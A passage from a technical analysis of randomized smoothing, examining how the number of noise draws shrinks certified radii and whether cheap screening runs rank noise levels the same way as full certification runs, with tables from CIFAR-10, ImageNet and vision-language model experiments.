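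The weak point is the constant 1.64, which is better understood as a rough average that may fit one model well and another badly. Calculating c(p) from the paper's expression gives 1.7 at p = 0.8, 1.3 at 0.95, 1.6 at 0.99 and 2.8 at 0.999, and it grows without limit as p approaches 1. Most test images are near that end, where the normal approximation is also least accurate.

Sigma cancels out of the ratio, but the loss can still depend on the noise level. In practice more noise lowers p, so changing sigma changes the distribution of p over which the formula averages. Seferis and colleagues conclude that the loss does not depend on the noise level, which follows only if that distribution is the same at every noise level.

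They also derived a limit on lost certified accuracy. To count as certified at a radius r, an input needs p of at least Φ(r/σ), where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function. With n draws, it needs that much plus the margin. The margin is at most z_alpha/(2√n), because p(1 − p) never exceeds one quarter. If p is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, a band of that width contains a share of inputs equal to twice its width, so

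lost certified accuracy ≤ z_alpha/√n

The formula allows a loss of up to 31 percentage points with 100 draws, 9.8 with 1,000 and 3.1 with 10,000. This result depends on p being spread evenly across images, which is unrealistic at large radii. At sigma = 0.25, an image needs p of at least 0.977 to be certified at r = 0.5. An even spread would put fewer than 5% of images above that value, but the ImageNet network of Cohen and colleagues certifies 49% there. With 100 draws, it loses all 49 points, which exceeds the formula's maximum of 31. At sigma = 0.50 and r = 1.5, it loses all 29 points of certified accuracy with 1,000 draws, although the formula allows a loss of at most 9.8.

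### Prediction and measurement

Seferis and colleagues tested the formulas on networks that Cohen and colleagues had published, four for CIFAR-10 and three for ImageNet, each trained for its own noise level. They certified every 20th CIFAR-10 test image and every 100th ImageNet validation image, 500 from each dataset. They set alpha to 0.001 and varied the number of noise draws from 25 to 10,000.

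The next table compares their measurements with the formula at Θ = 1.64. Each figure is the average certified radius as a share of the average at 10,000 draws, and the ranges show how this share varies across noise levels.

| Draws | Predicted | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | below 0 | 22–24% | 20–22% |
| 50 | 30% | 38–41% | 32–36% |
| 100 | 52% | 51–55% | 44–49% |
| 250 | 72% | 65–72% | 56–61% |
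| 500 | 81% | 73–80% | 63–69% |
| 1,000 | 88% | 81–87% | 70–82% |

The formula gets the general shape right and is close for CIFAR-10 from 100 draws up. At 25 draws it predicts a negative radius, but it assumes at least 30. From 250 draws up, its predictions are mostly too high, and for ImageNet at 500 draws they are off by 12 to 18 percentage points. A developer could use the formula to choose a screening budget, but it isn't accurate enough to correct the scores of individual noise levels.

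The measurements also show how far the loss depends on sigma. This is the share of the average radius that survives a cut from 10,000 draws to 1,000:

| Noise level | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 81% | not tested |
| 0.25 | 83% | 70% |
| 0.50 | 86% | 82% |
| 1.00 | 87% | 76% |

The share of the radius that survives the smaller budget is only approximately independent of sigma. On CIFAR-10 it rises steadily with sigma, and the exact bound suggests why. An input with a unanimous vote at both budgets keeps 77% of its radius, which is the ratio of the two ceilings, while an input with p = 0.95 keeps about 91% and one with p = 0.6 about 60%. At sigma = 0.12, the average radius with 10,000 draws is 2.0 sigma, so many images must be near the ceiling. At sigma = 1.00, the average is only 0.5 sigma, and the ceiling restricts far fewer images. The small budget therefore shrinks radii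 by a larger share at low noise levels, which can affect how a screening run ranks them.

The ImageNet average radius of 0.602 at sigma = 0.50 and 1,000 draws looks like an error. It is 28% higher than the radius at 500 draws, while the increase at the other two noise levels is only 10% or 11%. An increase of 10% or 11% here would give a radius of about 0.52 and a surviving share of 71% instead of 82%.

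The 70% at sigma = 0.25 is also hard to explain. Only inputs with narrow majorities can keep less than 77%, and they contribute too little radius to pull the average down that far. The last ImageNet column may actually show results for 100,000 draws. Seferis and colleagues used that many for their plots, and they describe the ImageNet loss as a drop from 100,000 draws to 100, although the table stops at 10,000. If so, the ImageNet losses come from a larger reduction in draws than the table's labels indicate and are not comparable with those for CIFAR-10.

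Seferis and colleagues plotted the loss in certified accuracy at sigma = 0.50, averaged over radii, and it stayed below z_alpha/√n on both datasets. The average can stay this low despite large losses at particular radii because it includes many radii where the loss is small. In their plots, the curves for different budgets stay roughly the same distance apart until one reaches the largest radius its budget can certify and drops to zero.

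Seferis and colleagues suggest using the formula in reverse. A developer would certify an input with 100 draws, work out the p that would give that radius, and use it to predict the radius for more draws. This is reasonable, though imprecise, for split votes. It doesn't work after a unanimous vote, because 100 matching draws are consistent with any p from 0.933 to 1, so the radius from a full run could be anything from about 1.5 to 3.81 sigma. Cohen and colleagues made a similar projection by keeping the vote shares fixed and recalculating the bounds for other numbers of draws. When it starts from a small run, that method has the opposite fault of assuming that every unanimous vote would stay unanimous.

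### Results for vision-language models

In their 2025 paper on vision-language models, Seferis and colleagues loosened the assumptions. The radius formula with Θ = 1.64 no longer needs an even spread of p, only that nearly all inputs have p above 0.7. In fact, the proof in the earlier paper already worked for any distribution between 0.8 and 1. The extension to 0.7 is less convincing, since c(p) is about 2.5 there and the proof still uses 1.64. The new paper also states the ratio between two finite budgets directly:

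average radius with n draws ÷ average radius with N draws ≈ (1 − 1.64 · z_alpha/√n) / (1 − 1.64 · z_alpha/√N)

It defines z_alpha for a two-sided interval, which gives 3.29 instead of 3.09 at an alpha of 0.001. CERTIFY uses a one-sided bound, so 3.09 is the better match, but the difference is small. The predicted ratio for 100 draws against 1,000 is 56% with 3.29 and 59% with 3.09.

The limit on lost certified accuracy changes more, because it now applies to the average loss over many radii, chosen so that the required probability Φ(r/σ) is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. This removes the unrealistic assumption about p, but radii above 2σ get less than 5% of the weight, so a developer who cares about one large radius still has no useful limit on the loss there.

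The experiments used LLaVA 1.6, an open model that answers text prompts about images, with the language model Gemma 2 as the oracle that labels each answer harmful or harmless. The inputs were 40 harmful requests, each paired with an image. At sigma = 0.50, the average radius with 100 draws was about 60% of the average with 1,000 draws and about 50% of the average with 10,000, close to the predictions. With 80 to 100 draws, the model lost about 10% of the certified accuracy it had at 1,000 draws and about 15% of what it had at 10,000. Seferis and colleagues found a similar pattern at sigma = 0.25 and 1.00, with a second model, Llama 3.2, and with images chosen to match the requests.

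These tests show that the formula applies beyond image classifiers, but none used more than 10,000 draws. Compared with a run of 100,000 draws, the loss on requests that the model always refuses would look larger, because more draws raise the maximum radius that can be certified. Llama 3.2 has more requests with p close to 1 than LLaVA does, and Seferis and colleagues attribute this to Llama's stronger safety training. A safer model may therefore lose more of its certified radius in a small run.

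Answers to different noisy images don't depend on each other, so the computer can generate them in parallel. In the paper's timing tests on four NVIDIA A100 processors, certification took about 1.6 seconds for any number of draws up to about 50, 2.8 seconds for 100 and 38 seconds for 1,000. On such hardware, using fewer than about 50 draws shrinks the certificates and saves almost no time.

### Tighter bounds from the same draws

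A tighter statistical bound would increase the radius without any extra draws. Voráček shows that Clopper–Pearson intervals are the shortest valid intervals that always give the same bound for the same vote count, but they leave part of the permitted failure rate unused. With 100 draws, for example, the bound can't exceed 0.933, so it is never wrong for an input with a higher p.

Voráček randomises the bound with a number W, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so that the bound's failure rate is exactly alpha for every p. The new bound lies between the standard bound for the observed count and the standard bound for one more vote. After a unanimous vote, it is (alpha/W)^(1/n), which is never lower than the standard alpha^(1/n).

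With W at its midpoint of 0.5, the ceiling rises only slightly, from 1.50 to 1.55 sigma for 100 draws, from 2.46 to 2.50 for 1,000 and from 3.81 to 3.84 for 100,000. On CIFAR-10, Voráček found the clearest improvement at the far end of the certified-accuracy curve, which drops to zero less abruptly.

The program must draw W only once per certificate, because redrawing it until the radius looks good would break the guarantee. In about one unanimous vote in a thousand, W is no larger than alpha and the formula sets no finite limit on the radius. A developer who reports the average certified radius must therefore cap each radius, or one lucky draw could dominate the average.

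Other methods use more information than the winner's vote count. *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (Liang, 2025) bounds the gap between the top two classes jointly and also uses the model's confidence scores instead of votes. In one CIFAR-10 comparison that used these scores, certified accuracy at the largest radius tested rose from 25.9% to 34.7% with 100 draws, but only from 41.9% to 44.8% with 500.

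These results are weak evidence for an improvement over CERTIFY because the baseline, unlike CERTIFY, bounds each class separately and splits alpha between them. Another of Liang's comparisons reports exactly 53.8% certified accuracy at every radius from 3.0 to 4.5, where the baseline has dropped to zero. The paper doesn't explain this, and it looks like an error, because a finite number of votes should still limit the certified radius.

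Voráček also proves that no valid bound based on the winner's vote count is tighter than the randomized one. Better statistics can therefore raise the ceiling by only a few hundredths of a sigma, while going from 100 draws to 1,000 raises it by almost a full sigma.

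## When the cheap ranking agrees with the full ranking

A screening run gives smaller radii than the full run would, but this doesn't matter if the candidate settings stay in the same order. In published CIFAR-10 measurements, the order of the average radii changed only below 100 draws, and picking the wrong setting would have lowered the score by about 2%. Screening on certified accuracy at a fixed radius is riskier, because the best setting can score zero when there are too few draws.

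### What counts as agreement

Write S_j(n) for the score of setting j with n draws per input. The screening run uses a small budget n and the full run a large budget N. Two settings i and j show ranking transfer if

S_i(n) − S_j(n) and S_i(N) − S_j(N) have the same sign

If the signs are opposite, the pair is a rank reversal. Five candidates form ten such pairs, and a developer can ask for three levels of agreement:

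- **Same order.** None of the ten pairs reverses. A developer needs this to learn how the score changes with the noise.
- **Same winner.** The setting with the best screening score also has the best full-run score. Only the four pairs that include the full-run winner matter.
- **Small regret.** The setting that screening chose scores nearly as well in the full run as the best one does.

If the cheap and full rankings put the noise levels in the same order, they pick the same winner, and the regret is zero. However, two rankings can pick the same winner and still order the other settings differently, and regret can be zero with different winners if their full-run scores are tied. Someone who only wants a good noise level needs only small regret, so it doesn't matter if the cheap ranking swaps two poor settings, or two good ones with almost equal scores.

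Some reversals happen by chance and would disappear with more test images. This section covers systematic reversals, which happen because the small budget lowers one setting's expected score more than another's. In these cases, using more images only makes the wrong order look more certain.

### The argument for agreement

The case for trusting a cheap ranking rests on three premises:

1. Equal shrinkage: the smaller budget multiplies every candidate's score by about the same factor.
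2. Reachable radius: if the score is certified accuracy at r, the small budget is large enough for every candidate to certify r.
3. Clear gaps: the candidates differ by more than chance error, which a later section covers.

For the average certified radius (ACR), equal shrinkage alone preserves the whole order. If S_j(n) = k · S_j(N) for every setting, with the same positive k, then

S_i(n) − S_j(n) = k · (S_i(N) − S_j(N))

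and the two differences always have the same sign. The scaling formula in the 2025 paper by Seferis and colleagues provides such a k, since its ratio between two budgets doesn't contain sigma. The 2024 measurements also led Seferis and colleagues to conclude that the loss is about the same at every noise level.

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) take the opposite view in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, arguing that changing the budget can change the ranking of models by ACR because inputs with a lower top-class probability p need more draws to certify. Their example uses an invented pair of classifiers, so it doesn't show how often this happens between real noise levels.

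The factors don't have to be exactly equal. Let k_i be the share of its full-run ACR that setting i keeps in screening. If i leads j in the full run, it also leads in screening as long as

S_i(N) / S_j(N) > k_j / k_i

A setting that leads another by 20% in screening also leads in the full run, unless the share of the score that remains in the full run is at least 20% larger for the other setting. By the same inequality, if the largest remaining share is at most 12% above the smallest, the best setting in the full run can be at most 12% better than the one selected by screening.

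Screening can change which setting has the higher certified accuracy even if it shrinks every radius by the same proportion. Suppose it makes every radius 15% smaller. An input then counts as certified at radius r only if its full-run radius is at least r/0.85, so screening at 0.45 compares the settings at a full-run radius of about 0.53. In the CIFAR-10 results of Cohen and colleagues, sigma = 0.25 leads sigma = 0.50 by six percentage points at a radius of 0.25 and trails by one point at 0.5. Their accuracy curves cross at about 0.46, so at 0.45 the full run would favour sigma = 0.25 and the screen would favour sigma = 0.50.

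This kind of reversal does little harm because it happens close to a crossing, where the two settings perform almost equally well. Here the regret would be less than half a percentage point. But the shrinkage is not guaranteed to be equal, and Seferis and colleagues say they can make no general claim about certified accuracy at a particular radius, because the loss depends on how p varies across the test set.

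### Average radius on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The 2024 measurements allow a direct test for ACR, since Seferis and colleagues certified the same networks at seven budgets. These are the CIFAR-10 averages:

| Draws | Sigma 0.12 | Sigma 0.25 | Sigma 0.50 | Sigma 1.00 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.055 | 0.090 | 0.119 | 0.111 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 0.091 | 0.152 | 0.206 | 0.202 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.121 | 0.203 | 0.276 | 0.284 | 1.00 |
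| 250 | 0.154 | 0.258 | 0.354 | 0.371 | 1.00 |
| 500 | 0.174 | 0.292 | 0.395 | 0.410 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.192 | 0.319 | 0.430 | 0.448 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 0.238 | 0.385 | 0.501 | 0.513 | 1.00 |

Sigma = 0.50 ranks first with 25 or 50 draws. With 100 or more, sigma = 1.00 ranks first and the whole order matches the one at 10,000 draws. A screen with 25 draws would therefore order five of the six pairs correctly but put the wrong setting first. The regret would be 0.012, or 2.3% of the best score, which few developers would mind.

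At each of these budgets, the average radius shrinks by different proportions at different noise levels. With 25 draws, sigma = 0.50 keeps 23.8% of its average radius at 10,000 draws and sigma = 1.00 keeps 21.6%. The first share is 10% larger than the second, which is enough to reverse the 2.4% lead that sigma = 1.00 has at 10,000 draws. Across the budgets below 10,000 draws, the largest share kept is 7% to 12% larger than the smallest. The average radii at the other neighbouring noise levels differ by 30% and 62% at 10,000 draws, too much for this unequal shrinkage to reorder them.

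On ImageNet, sigma = 1.00 ranks first at every budget, followed by 0.50 and 0.25. This is an easier test, because even the closest pair is 19% apart in the last column. The budgets may also span a wider range than the table's labels indicate. The last column is labelled 10,000 draws, but its averages of 0.477, 0.734 and 0.875 nearly match the 0.476, 0.733 and 0.875 that Sun and colleagues report for ordinary noisy training at the standard 100,000. This supports the suspicion that the column really shows 100,000 draws. If it does, the ImageNet order held even when the budget fell by a factor of 4,000.

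The CIFAR-10 reversal is weaker evidence than it looks. Seferis and colleagues certified only 500 images and reported no error bars, and the two noise levels differ by only 0.008 at 25 draws and 0.004 at 50. Each noise level also has its own network, so a gap between levels reflects differences in training as well as in noise. Sun and colleagues report an ACR of 0.562 for ordinary noisy training on CIFAR-10 at sigma = 0.50 in their main comparison, but 0.525 for the same setting in a breakdown of their own method. Their result at sigma = 1.00, 0.534, falls between the two. Which noise level scores higher can therefore depend on training details, even with 100,000 draws.

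Still, the reversal is probably systematic, because the exact Clopper–Pearson bound on p predicts it. The certified accuracies that Cohen and colleagues published for these networks show roughly how p varies across the test images at each noise level. Applying the bound to those values of p gives average radii of about 0.117 for sigma = 0.50 and 0.11 for sigma = 1.00 with 25 draws. With 100 draws, the predicted averages are about 0.27 and 0.28, so sigma = 1.00 has the larger radius. All four predictions are close to the measured averages. However, the published accuracies stop at a radius of 1.5, so the predictions depend on an assumption about how the larger radii at sigma = 1.00 are distributed, and the predicted gaps are small enough that a different assumption could change the order.

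With 25 draws, CERTIFY abstains unless at least 21 votes agree. At sigma = 1.00, many images have narrow majorities, and most of these lose their certificates.

### The smallest usable budget

A developer who needs protection up to a particular radius will usually rank settings by certified accuracy at that radius. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), which places a diffusion denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier, certifies at sigma = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 and reports the best result, as is common practice. Sun and colleagues recommend doing this at each radius, partly because ACR has many faults as a score.

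This ranking fails if a candidate can't reach the radius at all. The lower bound on p after a unanimous vote is alpha^(1/n), and certifying r takes a bound of at least Φ(r/σ). Setting alpha^(1/n) ≥ Φ(r/σ) and solving for n gives the smallest usable budget:

n ≥ ln(alpha) / ln(Φ(r/σ))

At an alpha of 0.001, this minimum rises from 40 draws for a target of one sigma to about 29,700 for 3.5 sigma. The target radius is the same for every candidate, so it is a larger multiple of sigma when the noise is low, and low-noise candidates need far more draws:

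| Target radius | Sigma 0.25 | Sigma 0.50 | Sigma 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 301 | 40 | 19 |
| 0.75 | 5,114 | 100 | 27 |
| 1.00 | about 218,000 | 301 | 40 |
| 1.50 | over a billion | 5,114 | 100 |
| 2.00 | over a billion | about 218,000 | 301 |

Suppose the target radius is 0.75 and the screening budget is 1,000 samples. At sigma = 0.25, the largest radius that screening can certify is 0.62, so this setting gets a certified accuracy of zero at the target, however good the model is. The full run can certify radii up to 0.95 at the same sigma, so this setting could still rank first there.

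Sun and colleagues certified real CIFAR-10 networks on which this can be tried. The networks came from seven training methods: ordinary noisy training, five methods from other groups (MACER, SmoothAdv, Consistency, SmoothMix and CAT-RS) and one of their own. The next table gives their certified accuracy at 0.75 with the standard budget. Screening with 1,000 draws would select sigma = 0.50 for all seven methods, because sigma = 0.25 scores zero and sigma = 1.00 scores well below 0.50. The last column shows the regret in percentage points.

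| Training method | Sigma 0.25 | Sigma 0.50 | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary noisy training | 32.4% | 34.0% | 0 |
| MACER | 40.8% | 42.1% | 0 |
| SmoothAdv | 47.5% | 41.7% | 5.8 |
| Consistency | 46.0% | 42.9% | 3.1 |
| SmoothMix | 45.0% | 43.3% | 1.7 |
| CAT-RS | 48.2% | 44.6% | 3.6 |
| Sun and colleagues' method | 48.3% | 44.4% | 3.9 |

The screen's choice is wrong for five of the seven. It happens to be right for ordinary noisy training, so a developer who had tested the procedure only on networks trained this way would have seen no problem.

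The same effect appears on ImageNet with ordinary noisy training. At radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, the noise level that did best in the full runs of Cohen and colleagues would score zero with 100 draws. Screening would choose the next level up each time, which lowers certified accuracy by three or four percentage points. With 1,000 draws, the best level becomes usable at radii of 0.5 and 1.0 but not at 1.5.

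Sending the best two settings to the full run doesn't reliably solve this problem. A setting with a score of zero is last, or tied for last, so it won't be on the shortlist. But a shortlist of two would have included the true winner in the CIFAR-10 reversal in average radius, because it came second.

A round number of draws can fall just short of what a given radius requires. In *RRISE*, for example, the standard smoothing runs on CIFAR-10 use sigma = 0.25 and 500, 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 draws. With 5,000 draws, the largest radius that can be certified is 0.748, so the certified accuracy at 0.75 must be zero. Only the 10,000-draw run could give a higher value. By contrast, *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* used 10,000 draws on ImageNet. For radii in steps of 0.5, that is enough to reach every combination of noise level and radius that 100,000 draws can reach, except a radius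 of 3.5 at sigma = 1.00.

A run with enough draws to certify the target radius may still have too few for a fair comparison. With 301 draws and a target of two sigma, an image is certified only if the vote is unanimous. An image with p = 0.995 has a true radius of 2.58 sigma, well above the target, but its vote is unanimous only 22% of the time. With 1,000 draws, the image can have up to nine dissenting votes and is certified about 97% of the time.

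### Two opposite biases

A small budget can bias the ranking towards either high or low noise, depending on the target radius. The reasoning below is based on the formulas, because none of the published experiments measured these biases directly.

The ceiling puts low noise levels at a disadvantage because it is a fixed multiple of sigma. Halving sigma halves the largest radius that the screen can certify, but the target stays the same.

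The estimation margin puts settings where many images have p near one half at a disadvantage, because those images lose most or all of their radius in a small run. These are often the high-noise settings. An image with p below about 0.84 has a radius under one sigma, so the drop in certified accuracy between radius zero and radius one sigma shows how common such images are. In Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, they make up 21% of the correctly classified images at sigma = 0.25, 35% at 0.50 and 53% at 1.00.

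On ImageNet the share is only 19% at sigma = 0.50 and 25% at 1.00, probably partly because the images are larger. Cohen and colleagues point out that large images stay recognisable under stronger noise. They prove that doubling an image's width and height lets a classifier tolerate twice the sigma, because averaging each block of four pixels halves the noise and recovers the smaller image. A noise level that leaves many narrow majorities on CIFAR-10 may therefore leave few on ImageNet, and the bias against high noise should begin at a larger sigma there.

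One way to put both biases on the same scale is to calculate how large an image's true radius must be for an even chance of certification at the target. Call this the break-even radius. With unlimited draws it would equal the target. With 1,000 draws it is always larger:

| Target radius | Break-even at sigma 0.25 | At sigma 0.50 | At sigma 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
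| 0.75 | out of reach | 0.85 | 0.89 |

At a target of 0.25, the screen's standard is much stricter for sigma = 1.00 than for sigma = 0.25. At 0.75, no image can pass at sigma = 0.25. At 0.50, the standard is the same for the two lower noise levels, so the comparison between them is fair.

With 10,000 draws and a target of 0.75, the break-even radii are 0.84, 0.78 and 0.79 from the lowest noise level to the highest. Sigma = 0.25 can now reach the target but is still at a disadvantage. At 100,000 draws they are 0.77, 0.76 and 0.76, and the bias almost disappears.

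A small invented test set shows both biases acting on the same pair of settings. It has 100 images:

- At sigma = 0.25, 50 images have p = 0.9995 and a true radius of 0.82, another 30 have p = 0.90 and a true radius of 0.32, and the model gets 20 wrong.
- At sigma = 1.00, 30 images have p = 0.95 and a true radius of 1.64, another 25 have p = 0.72 and a true radius of 0.58, and the model gets 45 wrong.

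The table gives the expected certified accuracy from the exact bound at an alpha of 0.001.

| Target radius | Draws | Sigma 0.25 | Sigma 1.00 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1,000 | 50% | 33% | 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 10,000 | 50% | 55% | 1.00 |
| 0.50 | 100,000 | 50% | 55% | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 1,000 | 0% | 30% | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 10,000 | 13% | 30% | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 100,000 | 50% | 30% | 0.25 |

At a target of 0.50, the screen with 1,000 draws wrongly ranks low noise first. The 25 images with p = 0.72 have a true radius of 0.58, which is above the target but below the break-even radius of 0.63, so only about three are certified. With 10,000 draws, almost all of them are certified and the ranking is correct.

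At a radius of 0.75, the screen wrongly ranks high noise first, even with 10,000 draws per image. This budget is almost twice the smallest usable one, but at sigma = 0.25 it allows an image only three dissenting votes, and an image with p = 0.9995 has five on average. A developer who checked only that the score was above zero would still choose the wrong setting and lose 20 percentage points of certified accuracy.

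In this example, sigma = 1.00 ranks first by average certified radius at both 1,000 and 100,000 draws, so the 1,000-draw ranking can match the full ranking for one score but not for another computed from the same votes.

Both biases may be visible in the CIFAR-10 averages. Sigma = 1.00 trails sigma = 0.50 by 7% with 25 draws, but leads by 5% with 250 and by 2% with 10,000. The margin could explain the deficit at 25 draws, because it removes the narrow majorities at sigma = 1.00. The ceiling could explain why the lead shrinks after 250 draws, because sigma = 0.50 has more images with nearly unanimous votes and gains more when the ceiling rises. With 500 images, though, part of this pattern may be chance.

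### Conditions for expecting agreement

For average certified radius, a screen with at least 100 draws should pick the best candidate if its lead is larger than the difference in shrinkage between candidates. That difference was at most 12% in the CIFAR-10 measurements. If the lead is smaller, the screen may pick the wrong candidate, but the regret is then no larger than the difference in shrinkage. The 12% figure comes from four networks with the same design and training method, and shrinkage could vary more among candidates whose values of p differ more.

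For certified accuracy at r, the developer can check before making any draws whether a setting can certify r with the planned number of draws. Settings with sigma below r/3.81 cannot certify r even in a full run of 100,000 draws, so the developer can drop them. Settings with sigma between r/3.81 and r/2.46 can certify r in the full run but not in a screen with 1,000 draws. For r = 0.75, that range is 0.20 to 0.30. Candidates in this range need more screening draws or a place in the full run regardless of their screening score.

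The remaining candidates need a budget well above the smallest usable one. At ten times that minimum, the break-even radius is about 2.18 sigma for a target of two sigma and 3.13 sigma for a target of three. The ranking should then carry over to the full run if the better setting's accuracy curve stays higher from the target radius to the break-even radius. If the curves cross in that range, the ranking may reverse, and the regret will be small only if the curves stay close together.

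Sun and colleagues observe that one model is better than another under every certification setting if, for every threshold from 0.5 to 1, it has a larger share of inputs with p above that threshold. This holds because a higher p makes a high vote count more likely, whatever the number of draws. The rule compares models at the same sigma, so it can help choose, for example, how much noise to use in training or which denoiser to put in front of the classifier. It rarely helps choose between values of sigma, because raising sigma usually lowers p but increases the certified radius for each value of p.

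## How the choice of score changes the ranking

Even if a screening run ranks the settings in the same order as the full run, a developer using the wrong score can pick an unsuitable noise level. The figures below show how much the choice of score matters for the CIFAR-10 networks that Sun and colleagues trained with their own method. They come from full runs with 100,000 draws, so a small budget can't explain why the scores rank the settings differently.

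| Score | Sigma 0.25 | Sigma 0.50 | Sigma 1.00 | Best sigma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy at 0.5 | 59.3% | 49.6% | 36.5% | 0.25 |
| Certified accuracy at 1.0 | 0% | 38.9% | 31.1% | 0.50 |
| Certified accuracy at 2.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.6% | 1.00 |
| Average certified radius | 0.564 | 0.760 | 0.844 | 1.00 |

A developer who needs protection up to a radius of 0.5 but ranks by average certified radius (ACR) would pick sigma = 1.00 and give up 23 percentage points of certified accuracy.

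### Certified accuracy at one radius

Certified accuracy at r depends only on how many inputs pass a threshold. At sigma = 0.50 and r = 0.5, an image counts once the lower bound on p reaches 0.841. An image with a bound of 0.85 therefore counts as much as one with 0.9999, while an image with 0.83 doesn't count at all. This score suits a developer with a fixed requirement, but the ranking may not hold at any other radius.

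Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, show that the ranking of classifiers can change within the range of perturbation sizes that researchers normally use. They attacked CIFAR-10 networks from four robust training methods and limited how far each pixel value could move. Adversarial training had the lowest error of the four (38%) at a limit of 1/255, but the highest (92%) at 8/255, where the best method had 73%. They also prove that for any two sets of limits with none in common, there is a pair of classifiers where one has the lower error at every limit in the first set and the other has the lower error at every limit in the second. They recommend comparing whole curves of error against perturbation size.

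The threshold also means that extra draws change this score only when they push an input's bound past it. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example with certificates whose radii are whole numbers. Increasing the draws from 100,000 to a million raised the average bound on p, but no prompt reached the next whole radius.

### The average radius and the constant classifier

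ACR counts every increase in radius, so it has no such threshold. Sun and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using ACR, and their first objection is that a useless classifier can have an arbitrarily high ACR.

Take a classifier that ignores its input and always returns the most common class in the test set. With K classes, it is right on at least 1/K of the inputs. Noise never changes its answer, so p = 1 and every vote is unanimous. Each correct input therefore gets the largest radius the budget allows, and

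ACR ≥ (σ/K) · Φ⁻¹(alpha^(1/n))

The right-hand side grows without limit as n increases, but very slowly. To exceed an ACR of M, the classifier needs more than ln(alpha) / ln(Φ(MK/σ)) draws. (The paper's proof has this fraction upside down, but the theorem is correct.) On CIFAR-10 at sigma = 1.00, the constant classifier gets an ACR of 0.381 with 100,000 draws and would need about 150 million to match the 0.534 of ordinary noisy training.

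Sun and colleagues then show that which of two classifiers has the higher ACR can depend on the budget. Their example has two equally common classes, with sigma = 1 and alpha = 0.001. One classifier always predicts the same class, so it is right with p = 1 on half the inputs and wrong on the rest. The other is right with p = 0.9 on every input.

| Draws | Radius of a unanimous vote | ACR, constant classifier | Radius of a 90% vote | ACR, 90% classifier | Leader |
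|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.131 | 0.565 | 0.544 | 0.544 | constant |
| 100 | 1.501 | 0.750 | 0.756 | 0.756 | 90% |
| 200 | 1.826 | 0.913 | 0.909 | 0.909 | constant |

The constant classifier's ACR is half the radius of a unanimous vote, because half its inputs count as zero. The order reverses twice because the two radii grow for different reasons. From 50 to 100 draws, the 90% classifier gains more as its estimation margin shrinks. But its radius cannot exceed 1.28, while the radius of a unanimous vote keeps growing.

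The 90% column gives the values for a run in which exactly 90% of the votes agree. In a real run the count varies, and averaging over the possible counts gives about 0.560, 0.766 and 0.915. With these averages, the 90% classifier is still slightly ahead at 200 draws, and the second reversal comes a little later. By 250 draws, the constant classifier leads by about 0.01.

The ranking by certified accuracy also depends on the budget, but with enough draws the better classifier ranks first. At r = 1.0, the constant classifier scores 50% with any of these budgets. The 90% classifier scores about 6% with 100 draws and almost 100% with 1,000.

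### What carries over to noise levels

The example compares two models at the same sigma, not two noise levels, but the same mechanism applies to noise levels. A level with many nearly unanimous votes keeps gaining from extra draws after other levels have almost stopped gaining. However, the order of the CIFAR-10 averages changed only below 100 draws.

Comparing noise levels adds a problem that the example leaves out, because the constant classifier's ACR is proportional to sigma. Its score therefore rises with more noise, even without more draws. On CIFAR-10 with 100,000 draws, it would score 0.857 at sigma = 2.25, which is higher than the best network's score in the table at the start of this section.

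A real network can come close to this behaviour. In *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2021) smoothed a CIFAR-10 network trained without noise. At sigma = 0.50, its accuracy was zero on at least eight of the ten classes and 98% on its best class. A developer who tries several noise levels on one fixed network should check accuracy class by class, because ACR alone may not reveal that the network has stopped telling the classes apart.

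### Easy inputs count for more

The second objection concerns real models. The radius an input gains per unit of p is the slope of the radius formula, σ/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), where φ is the normal density. This slope is 2.5σ at p = 0.5, 5.7σ at 0.9 and 38σ at 0.99, and Sun and colleagues put it above 1,000σ close to 1. With 100,000 draws, raising an input from p = 0.99 to 0.999 adds about 0.7σ to its radius, the same amount as turning a misclassified input into a correct one with p = 0.76. Raising an input from p = 0.1 to 0.4 adds nothing, because it still has no certificate.

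A small budget removes much of this preference. With 100 draws, the step from 0.99 to 0.999 adds only about 0.12 sigma on average, because most votes are unanimous or nearly so at both probabilities. The ACR in a screening run therefore gives nearly perfect inputs less weight than the ACR in the full run, although both use the same formula.

Sun and colleagues argue that the preference has shaped a whole line of research. They reviewed 13 papers on smoothing from major conferences between 2020 and 2024. Of the ten that customised the model and claimed the best results so far, seven based the claim on ACR without being better at every radius. The next table gives their CIFAR-10 results at sigma = 0.50.

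| Training method | ACR | Accuracy at radius 0 | At 0.5 | At 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary noisy training | 0.562 | 68.7% | 45.7% | 23.7% |
| MACER | 0.680 | 64.7% | 49.5% | 34.0% |
| SmoothAdv | 0.684 | 65.3% | 49.9% | 33.7% |
| Consistency | 0.716 | 64.1% | 50.3% | 35.9% |
| SmoothMix | 0.738 | 60.6% | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 50.5% | 38.5% |
| Sun and colleagues' method | 0.760 | 59.3% | 49.6% | 38.9% |

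Every method with a higher ACR than ordinary training classifies fewer images correctly at radius zero. Sun and colleagues designed a method to exploit ACR. It discards training images that are hard for the network to classify, trains more often on easy images, and searches for noise that still makes the network misclassify those easy images. At sigma = 1.00, it discarded 42% of the training set and still had the highest ACR of all the methods.

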